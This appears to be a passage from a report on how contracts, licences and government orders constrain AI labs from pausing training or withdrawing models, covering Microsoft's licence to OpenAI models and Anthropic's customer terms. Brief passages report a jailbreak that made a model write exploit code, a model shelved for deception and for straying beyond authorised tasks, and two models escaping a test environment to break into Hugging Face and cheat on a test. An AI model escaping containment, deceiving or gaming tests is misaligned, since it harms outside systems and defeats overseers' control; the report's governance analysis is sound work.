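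In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. The July presentation put the total at $856 billion, about 43% more, though Stan cautions that this figure may also include other infrastructure. These are plans rather than contracts, and the total rose, so they are poor evidence that suppliers would let OpenAI pay less. But they do show how much OpenAI's expected needs can change within five months, while its contracts run for years.

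### Where the gas comparison fails

Gas producers could accept a low settlement partly because gas that a pipeline did not take stayed in the ground, and they could sell it later. A cloud company cannot store an unused hour of computing, and it still has to pay for the building and the chips. If it had borrowed 80% of their cost, a settlement at 37 cents on the dollar might not repay its lenders.

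A regulator could also spread the gas losses among millions of households and businesses, because it controlled what pipelines charged. No agency has that power over AI computing. OpenAI, its investors and its suppliers would bear the cost themselves unless the government covered it with public money.

The biggest difference is that gas producers had trouble finding other buyers at the contract price, while Oracle reported in September 2026 that demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply. If OpenAI paused alone under those conditions, its suppliers could probably rent much of the capacity to its competitors and accept a small settlement from OpenAI.

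If every leading lab stopped training at once, OpenAI's suppliers would have far more idle machines and fewer companies to rent them to. They would be in much the same position as the gas producers, with the added problem that they could not save unused machine time to sell later, as producers can by leaving gas in the ground.

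## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

If OpenAI withdrew its models from sale, Microsoft could probably keep selling them. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and neither company has announced any right for OpenAI to suspend the licence or recall a model on safety grounds. The current contract is unpublished, so it could contain such a right.

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave would make a pause expensive, whereas Microsoft's licence could leave a dangerous model in use.

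### The deals of 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan at the time to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people.

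Microsoft received models that it could run itself. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, and Elon Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 for its own products but kept the "autonomy to release our work ourselves" (*The Verge*, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). He did not claim that OpenAI could stop Microsoft from using its copy.

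Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a $100 million revenue target was important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response.

The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a say in "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and dissolution, according to GeekWire's documents. These decisions needed approval from the investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. GeekWire's list doesn't include pausing a training run or holding back a model, so Microsoft probably could not veto a pause. It could have vetoed a more drastic step, such as closing OpenAI or merging it with another lab.

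### What the AGI clause excluded

The early licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models but would presumably keep the ones it already had.

The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This nearly matches the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and it left the board considerable room for judgment.

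The 2023 agreement reportedly replaced that judgment with a financial test. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. The report said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI would need to show that it could earn the money, but would not need to have earned it already.

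A profit test is a poor measure of danger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little, while a harmless model that was excellent at office work might pass easily. A cautious board would also have found the test hard to use, because if it kept a new model off the market, it would have no sales to use as evidence. OpenAI's revenue was only a little over $20 billion in 2025, so $100 billion in profit was a long way off.

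### The October 2025 agreement

In the 2025 negotiations, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on that conversion. Microsoft wanted a licence that OpenAI could not end by declaring AGI, and it got one, along with a stake of about 27% and OpenAI's commitment to buy more Azure services.

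Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI had to make the declaration first, so the panel could reject one but not start the process. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company has explained this phrase, and its effect on a pause depends on the contract. If guardrails are a condition of the licence, OpenAI might be able to withhold a model that nobody knew how to make safe. If the phrase only obliges Microsoft to filter and monitor what it deploys, Microsoft could take the model and decide for itself which filters were good enough. In either case, the guardrails applied only to models developed after AGI,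 so OpenAI could not rely on them for a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

Under the agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its longer-lasting rights included model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and fine-tuning models. With these, a company as large as Microsoft could operate and adapt a model without OpenAI's help.

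Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing thresholds, which OpenAI described as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. If the thresholds are upper limits, Microsoft could have responded to a training pause at OpenAI by using OpenAI's methods to train a model larger than any on the market in 2025.

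### What changed in April 2026

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their terms had not changed, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI prompted the statement. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

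Two months later, the companies rewrote the agreement. The table compares the October terms with those Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, which appear to still be in force in December 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, with guardrails for models after AGI | Through 2032; no public word on guardrails |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
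| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for software developers only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first |
| Licence to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | No public word |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

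Most commentators concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft reported this as fact, while Willison called it his best reading of the announcement. His evidence is that OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

That phrase applies only to the revenue-share payments, but the rest of the announcement mostly supports the same conclusion. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods. The April amendment ended the exclusivity outright and set a fixed end date for the revenue-share payments. Only the research rights could still depend on AGI, and the companies have not said whether they do.

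The change in payments makes a service pause more costly for OpenAI. If OpenAI withdraws a model and Microsoft continues to offer it on Azure, customers who need the model can switch to Microsoft. Microsoft no longer owes OpenAI a share of those sales, as it did before April.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft should be easier to manage. Unlike a minimum-spend commitment, they are a percentage of its revenue, so they would shrink if its sales did. The companies have announced a maximum for these payments but no minimum. Microsoft would therefore lose income during a long service pause, and might never recover it unless the contract extends the payments beyond 2030.

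### Existing models and new ones

The published terms don't require OpenAI to train or release a new model. The promise that products will "ship first on Azure" only determines where a product is released first. OpenAI could therefore stop training more capable models without breaking any publicly known promise to Microsoft, which would then have no new OpenAI models to use.

Microsoft's rights are harder to determine for a finished model that OpenAI decides to hold back. The October agreement put "models intended for internal deployment or research only" in the same category as research methods, and Microsoft's rights to that category end sooner. Its rights to a held-back model could therefore depend on why OpenAI says it built the model.

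OpenAI might finish a model in 2027, find that it is dangerous, and keep it for safety experiments. If the model counts as internal and the October terms still apply, Microsoft would have rights to it through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that happens sooner. Those rights may not include the weights. The announcement excludes weights from research property but doesn't make clear how that affects internal models. If OpenAI built the model for sale and only delayed it, Microsoft could argue that it is an ordinary model, to which Microsoft has rights through 2032. Microsoft might then ask a court to order OpenAI to hand the model over.

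OpenAI would do better to label a model as internal before training starts, because that would be easier to defend than relabelling it after a bad safety test. But a lab usually discovers that a model is dangerous only after building it.

A service pause would come too late to keep a model from Microsoft, which would already have the right to use it and probably a copy. OpenAI could refuse to supply updates or technical support. That would gradually make Microsoft's version less attractive than newer models, but would not stop Microsoft from using it.

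### The week Microsoft prepared to continue without OpenAI

Microsoft's rights mattered most in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. The board's stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it did not announce a pause. But for several days OpenAI seemed at risk of collapse, and Microsoft had to show that it could manage without OpenAI.

On November 17, the day of the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a statement that the company's agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" (Microsoft, 2023). In an interview soon afterwards, he said that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to keep developing the technology and serving the existing products if OpenAI disappeared.

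Nadella was trying to reassure customers, so he had reason to make Microsoft's position sound as strong as possible. He also left out at least one apparent limit. OpenAI announced in 2025 that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, which suggests that it could not in 2023.

Microsoft's actions that weekend show that it did not think the licence was enough. It set up a subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff and estimated the cost of absorbing them at about $25 billion, including the shares they stood to lose. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. The licence would have let Microsoft keep selling GPT-4, but Microsoft needed the researchers to build a successor quickly.

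This would be a serious problem for a board that wanted to pause, because employees who disagreed could move to Microsoft, where they would have the models they had been working on and plenty of computing power. In 2023, employees' threat to move was enough to bring Altman back as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

Microsoft also influenced who replaced OpenAI's departing directors, although it had no seat on the board. GeekWire reproduces messages in which Altman asked Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer about possible directors, and they rejected some of the names. A partner with that much influence might not need a contractual right to object to a pause.

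### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures in 2021 for a joint Deployment Safety Board to check models before deployment, according to Microsoft's (2023) submission to the UK government before that year's AI Safety Summit. If a model reached certain levels of capability, the board had to review it before its first release or before one of the companies used it in a product. Staff prepared detailed records of the risks and of any tests by outsiders. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

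The submission describes a duty to review models but does not expressly give the board a veto. Former OpenAI employees and journalists have written of the board's "approval" or "clearance", so people at the companies seem to have expected a product to wait for a favourable decision. If so, the board could block a release or a new use of a model by withholding approval. Nothing in the submission suggests that the board could stop a training run. Microsoft also does not explain who would decide if the two companies disagreed, or what would happen if one went ahead anyway.

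Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

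Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. In a later version, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), Shaw "initially" denied the claims, which implies that Microsoft changed its account.

Evidence from 2026 supports Kokotajlo's account. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but given Campbell's testimony and Microsoft's apparent retreat, it is probably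 right in outline.

Campbell did not think the model itself was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted the companies to have a process they could rely on once models became more powerful. The test is also a precedent for a release pause, because Microsoft had a working copy of GPT-4 and could make it available to the public before OpenAI had released it. OpenAI's advice and the missing review had no practical effect.

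According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need the board's review, and that this was untrue. If she is right, senior people at both companies were willing to treat the review as optional.

The companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 do not mention the board. It may still exist, but OpenAI has not publicly indicated that Microsoft's licence depends on the board's approval.

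### Whether the AGI clause ever worked as a brake

OpenAI presented the AGI clause as protecting its mission. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". On this view, Microsoft could profit from ordinary products, but a board with no duty to make money would control the systems that could do the most harm. The clause gave OpenAI a way to cut off a major partner because a model had become too capable, which no published Anthropic contract gives Anthropic.

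Others saw the clause mainly as a bargaining tool. Fortune (2025) describes it as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered making such a declaration by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. OpenAI would then have been releasing a product to escape a contract, which is nearly the opposite of pausing for safety.

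The way the clause ended fits the second view better. OpenAI gave up its sole power to declare AGI in the deal that secured Microsoft's consent to its restructuring. A board that thought the clause essential to human safety would have been reluctant to trade it for a new corporate structure. A defender could reply that OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money and stay at the frontier, and that an expert panel would be more credible than a board with a commercial interest in the answer. The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI falsely, but its review would also have delayed a sincere declaration.

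Even in its original form, the clause would have been hard to use for a pause. It depended on a model's general ability, so it did not cover a model that was dangerous in only one area. The clause was in force during the India test, but OpenAI could not have invoked it because nobody thought GPT-4 was AGI. The clause also did not let OpenAI suspend Microsoft's access for a few months while researchers investigated a problem. OpenAI would have had to end Microsoft's access to all future models, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with computing power, would almost certainly have sued.

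There is no public record that OpenAI ever invoked the AGI clause or that the clause delayed a deployment. It may have made Microsoft more willing to compromise on other matters. The nonprofit board probably valued it as a protection in 2019, when AGI seemed remote and its definition was still broad. After the definition reportedly changed to a $100 billion profit test, a board probably could not have used the clause to respond to a safety emergency.

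### Whether Microsoft would carry on

Microsoft has a lot to lose if OpenAI fails. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. If OpenAI paused briefly and asked Microsoft to do the same, Microsoft might agree in order to protect the relationship.

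Whether Microsoft agreed to withdraw a model would depend heavily on OpenAI's reasons for asking. If OpenAI gave it specific evidence that the model was helping people carry out attacks, Microsoft would take a serious legal risk by continuing to serve it. Microsoft's own safety review might also recommend withdrawal. Microsoft could refuse more easily if OpenAI cited only a general concern about the pace of AI development, since customers have built the models into their daily work and Microsoft's engineers might disagree about the danger.

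Microsoft's refusal would also make it harder for OpenAI to continue its own pause. The public would still be exposed to the model, while OpenAI would lose the sales it needs to pay Oracle and its other suppliers. OpenAI's directors could reasonably conclude that the pause was losing the company revenue without reducing the risk.

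## Models withdrawn or held back in 2026, and what customers were owed

Business customers have much weaker claims on Anthropic than its cloud suppliers do. Anthropic's standard contract lets it stop serving a customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. In June 2026 a government order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off access to its two strongest models, and its customer contracts do not seem to have prevented this.

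### What the standard terms allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use Claude through its API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Large customers may have negotiated different terms, and consumers have a separate agreement. The table describes the version in force in late November 2026.

| What Anthropic may do | Notice it must give | Condition |
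|---|---|---|
| End the contract for convenience | 30 days | None |
| End the contract for cause | 30 days | The customer has materially breached it and does not fix the breach in that time |
| End the contract because of the law | None in advance | Anthropic reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service |
| Suspend all or part of the service | Reasonable efforts to notify the customer | One of several listed grounds |
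| Change the terms | 30 days, or none if the law has changed | None |

Anthropic's grounds for suspending a customer include a risk to the service or an attack on it, the customer's breach of the usage rules, a legal prohibition and a material increase in the cost of providing the service. They also include a vendor cutting off something Anthropic needs, so if SpaceX took back its data centres, Anthropic could suspend the customers it served from them. Anthropic owes nothing for losses that a permitted suspension causes.

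A voluntary safety pause does not fit this list well. The terms refer to a risk "to" the services, which seems to mean a threat to Anthropic's systems rather than from its models. If Anthropic's researchers found that Claude could help people build a biological weapon, Anthropic could suspend any customer who tried to use it that way, but it would have no clear ground for suspending the rest. It could give everyone 30 days' notice, but that is a long time to keep serving such a dangerous model.

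Anthropic probably does not need any of these rights to withdraw a single model. The terms let customers use "the Services" without naming a model. They set no minimum period of availability for a model and offer no credits for downtime, although Anthropic's service-specific rules could add such promises. Anthropic provides the service "as available" and does not promise uninterrupted use. A customer could point out that the terms incorporate a page listing the price of each model, but a price list does not usually oblige a seller to keep selling everything on it.

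Withdrawing every model at once would be harder to defend, because the customer would have no service. Anthropic could prepare for that by adding safety to its standard terms as a reason for withdrawing service. It can change those terms on 30 days' notice without negotiating with each customer.

### What a customer could recover

Even a customer that proved a breach would recover little under these terms. They exclude lost profits, lost business and the cost of buying a substitute, the main losses a company would suffer if its software suddenly stopped working. Most of what the customer could recover is money it had paid in advance for service it never received. The terms also cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

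For a fast-growing customer, that cap is low relative to current spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If a customer's monthly bill rose steadily from $100,000 to $900,000 over the year, it paid about $6 million in total, so the cap would equal less than seven months of its current spending.

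Anthropic's exposure would reach its upper limit if every business customer was on the standard terms, proved a breach and recovered the full cap. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. According to Kahn, roughly 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. If that share held, and revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was between the figures for the quarters before and after it, these customers paid about $28 billion to $30 billion over twelve months. That is less than half of the $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, that Anthropic had coming due in the following year. The real liability would be far smaller, since few customers would have direct losses near the cap.

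Customers would also find it hard to act together, because they must arbitrate individually and give up the right to join a class action. Before arbitration, they must spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally. Either side can still ask for a court order, but an order requiring Anthropic to keep serving a customer would help little if Anthropic could end the contract 30 days later.

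The limits may be less reliable when a model causes harm. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports the company's warning that it is unclear whether contractual limits on liability will hold up for the actions of AI agents. People outside the contract have not agreed to any limit, so a company whose systems were damaged by an agent could sue without regard to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic also warns in its S-1, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to withdraw a dangerous model, because its debts to victims might not be capped as its debts to customers would be.

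### Longer contracts with minimum spending

Anthropic is trying to get firmer commitments from its customers. Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. These contracts resemble Anthropic's own agreements with cloud suppliers, except that Anthropic is the seller.

In June 2026, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. This figure combines deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they have not yet received, with amounts due under non-cancelable arrangements, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). If Anthropic withdrew every model, it would probably have to return unused prepayments and could not collect the rest. But even the full $10.8 billion is only about 4% of the roughly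 $249.5 billion it had after its November share sales.

It is not publicly known whether these contracts promise a particular model. A minimum spend in exchange for a discount suggests that the customer is buying an amount of use, which it can apply to any model Anthropic offers. But a company that commits tens of millions of dollars over three years has good reason to ask for more. It might want a named model kept available for a year, or several months' warning before Anthropic retires one. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months, so special promises to a small group could affect a large share of sales.

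Some buyers are wary of long commitments. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist them, and Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* describes large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. If customers keep refusing long commitments, Anthropic will have less dependable income during a pause, but also fewer commitments that a pause could break.

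Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Businesses that used Claude on Vertex, Google's AI platform, still contracted directly with Anthropic under its published terms (Anthropic, 2024). Where the customer's contract is with the cloud company instead, that company might have to pay refunds and then try to recover them from Anthropic. The resale agreements that would settle this are unpublished.

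### The order of June 12

A US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier, and the closely related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

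The order was a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with a foreign national, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

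The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane reports that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it had seen only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

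Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon took its findings to the White House, though some reports suggest it told Anthropic first. If the accounts are right, a commercial partner helped cause a withdrawal without using any contractual right.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. A business whose staff were all US citizens could therefore have argued that the law did not stop Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic had a good answer on the first evening, because its terms require only a reasonable belief that the service is prohibited, and it had no time to find out who worked for each customer. The terms also excuse failures caused by circumstances beyond Anthropic's reasonable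 control.

That answer would have weakened over time, since Anthropic could have started checking nationality or asked customers to do it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls. Anthropic could instead have argued that withdrawing two models while keeping the rest available did not breach its terms, whatever the order required.

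### What customers lost and received

Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Customers had had little time to build on Fable 5 and could go back to the models they had used the week before. The loss was probably greater for security teams, which use such models to find flaws in their own code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the models offline would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

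Customers who paid by usage had little to reclaim, since they were not using the withdrawn models, but subscribers had paid in advance. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded their Pro, Max or Team plans between June 9 and June 14, if they cancelled by June 20. In its statement, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not confirm those dates or mention compensation.

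Spencer Fane mentions no customer that claimed damages. This is weak evidence that nobody complained, because arbitration is usually private and the models came back before the 45-day period for informal settlement would have ended. A company with a serious grievance might also have preferred to negotiate a discount.

The withdrawal did little visible damage to Anthropic's sales. Rijo reports revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, which included almost all of the 19 days. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. A longer withdrawal, or one that included the older models, could have been much more costly. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that government actions could reduce revenue and cause disruption.

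The episode showed that Anthropic could disable a model for all its customers within hours. A lab that found its own evidence of danger could do the same. It would lack the legal protection of a government order, but its standard terms would probably protect it enough if it disabled only a single model.

### The commitments attached to restoration

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic made several commitments. According to Spencer Fane, it agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models. It also agreed to the following practical steps:

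- give the government access to frontier models before release
- share information about jailbreaks quickly
- set aside computing power for joint research
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also added a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or responses. It blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, called the result "extraordinarily strong".

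None of the reported commitments requires Anthropic to train, release or keep serving a model, so they should not obstruct a voluntary pause. Early access could make a release pause easier to justify, because government testers might confirm the lab's concerns. The joint research would presumably have to continue during a pause, but Anthropic could supply computing power for it from machines the pause had left idle.

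The settlement gives customers no protection against another sudden withdrawal. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, but set no criteria for deciding when circumstances had changed. Spencer Fane points out that the government consulted no customers before imposing or lifting the controls.

### The protections customers may now demand

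Anthropic expects some customers to ask for extra contractual protections because of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Nolan. The June order gave them another reason. Spencer Fane suggests several terms, and the table gives the likely effect of each on a voluntary pause, though these effects are inferred.

| Term a customer might request | Likely effect on a voluntary pause |
|---|---|
| Fees stop while a model is unavailable | The lab loses income but owes nothing more |
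| The lab helps customers move to another model | Withdrawal costs the lab more but disrupts customers less |
| The customer may switch to a competitor's model despite an exclusivity clause | The lab loses sales faster |
| Remedies apply if the lab admits it has lost control of a model | The lab has a financial reason to avoid admitting it |
| The lab guarantees that its models showed no uncontrolled behaviour in tests | The lab has to withdraw a model that fails, or has a reason to test less |

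A cautious lab would benefit from helping its customers move to another model. If they can switch within a day, the lab can withdraw a model without seriously disrupting their businesses, and they will have less reason to oppose the withdrawal. However, the lab will lose revenue because some of those customers will not come back.

The terms that depend on admissions and test results could do more harm than good. A lab usually knows more than anyone else about how its model behaves, and safety decisions depend on employees reporting bad results promptly. If a single report could entitle hundreds of customers to compensation, managers would have a reason to define "uncontrolled" very narrowly. Customers could avoid much of this problem by asking for prompt notice of each incident instead of payment.

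### Models that developers chose to hold back

Anthropic and OpenAI each kept at least one strong model from the general public in 2026 without a government order to do so.

| Model | What the developer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Limited access to selected organisations in April | Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June |
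| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Said in August that it had no plans to release it | Staff continued to use it heavily |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved a release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer delaying a general release for safety reasons. Anthropic thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general use, so it gave access to cybersecurity professionals through a programme called Project Glasswing. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

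Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, although it held back Mythos Preview and most customers had no access to a model of that class until June 9. Anthropic might have earned even more by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but it had enough demand for its other models to do without those sales.

As a safeguard, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers, and Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. A business that had promised its own clients to delete data immediately might have been unable to use the model at all.

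Model 2 is a weaker example because Anthropic did not say it was withholding the model because of danger. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, but Anthropic said in a risk report that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Its employees used Model 2 for coding, agent tasks and generating data while the public could not use it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and said it was less confident in its assessment than before.

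OpenAI's decision came closer to a normal product launch. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 28) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Press reports described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Axios had reported earlier that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra, probably a previous version, because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

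### Whether contracts got in the way

No public evidence suggests that a contract obstructed any of these decisions. Anthropic's customers had no known right to Mythos Preview or Model 2, and its computing suppliers were paid either way. Google's revenue targets could have discouraged a delay, but Anthropic said it had exceeded them.

Microsoft could have claimed a right to GPT-6.1 Astra under its licence, because OpenAI had built the model for sale. Neither company has reported a dispute. Microsoft may have received a copy and chosen not to offer it, or it may have been content to wait because a successor was only weeks away. If OpenAI had held the model back for two years, Microsoft would have had more reason to insist on its rights.

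The public record is also biased towards decisions that contracts did not prevent. Reporters are much more likely to learn that a company shelved a model than that executives considered shelving one and decided against it because they would have lost a customer or an investment. These cases therefore show that contracts allow some delays, but not how often commercial promises have led companies to release models they would otherwise have held back.

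### Why it is easier to withhold a new model

When a lab withholds a new model, its customers keep everything they already had, and few were promised the new one. They don't have to rewrite software, and the lab owes no refunds and keeps its existing income.

Withdrawing an established model is harder, even when the standard terms allow it. Customers may have tested their software against that model for months, and a replacement can respond differently to the same requests. Large customers may also have negotiated longer notice. Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties in June because Fable 5 was new. If the order had covered every version of Claude, customers would have lost tools they had relied on for a year or more, and Anthropic would have immediately lost most of its revenue.

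Neither kind of decision shows whether a lab could afford to stop training. Anthropic and OpenAI kept developing models throughout 2026, and a model held back one month usually had a successor on sale soon afterwards. Investors and suppliers could treat each delay as a postponed launch. A training pause would also remove the expected successor and much of the future revenue that the computing commitments depend on.

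### Keeping the strongest models in-house

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. They were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would be a more lasting kind of release pause. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

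An internal-only policy would break few publicly known promises to customers. Its main cost would be lost sales if a competitor released something better. A lab could recover some of that income by using its best model to improve the cheaper ones it sells, or to write software for its products.

The policy would do much less to reduce the risks inside the company. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Spencer Fane, one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI had not released to customers. Anthropic itself told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

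Internal use could also speed up the development of the next model. In August, Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 for coding and generating data. If an internal-only policy reduced sales, Anthropic would need fewer machines to serve customers, and its researchers could use the spare capacity for training.

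## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted and uninterrupted use

In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, and punished the company when it refused. Officials justified the punishment partly by arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic was not trying to pause anything, but the same argument would apply to any lab that wanted to withdraw a model.

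### The contract and its two limits

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's text does not appear to be public, but the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the terms that caused the dispute.

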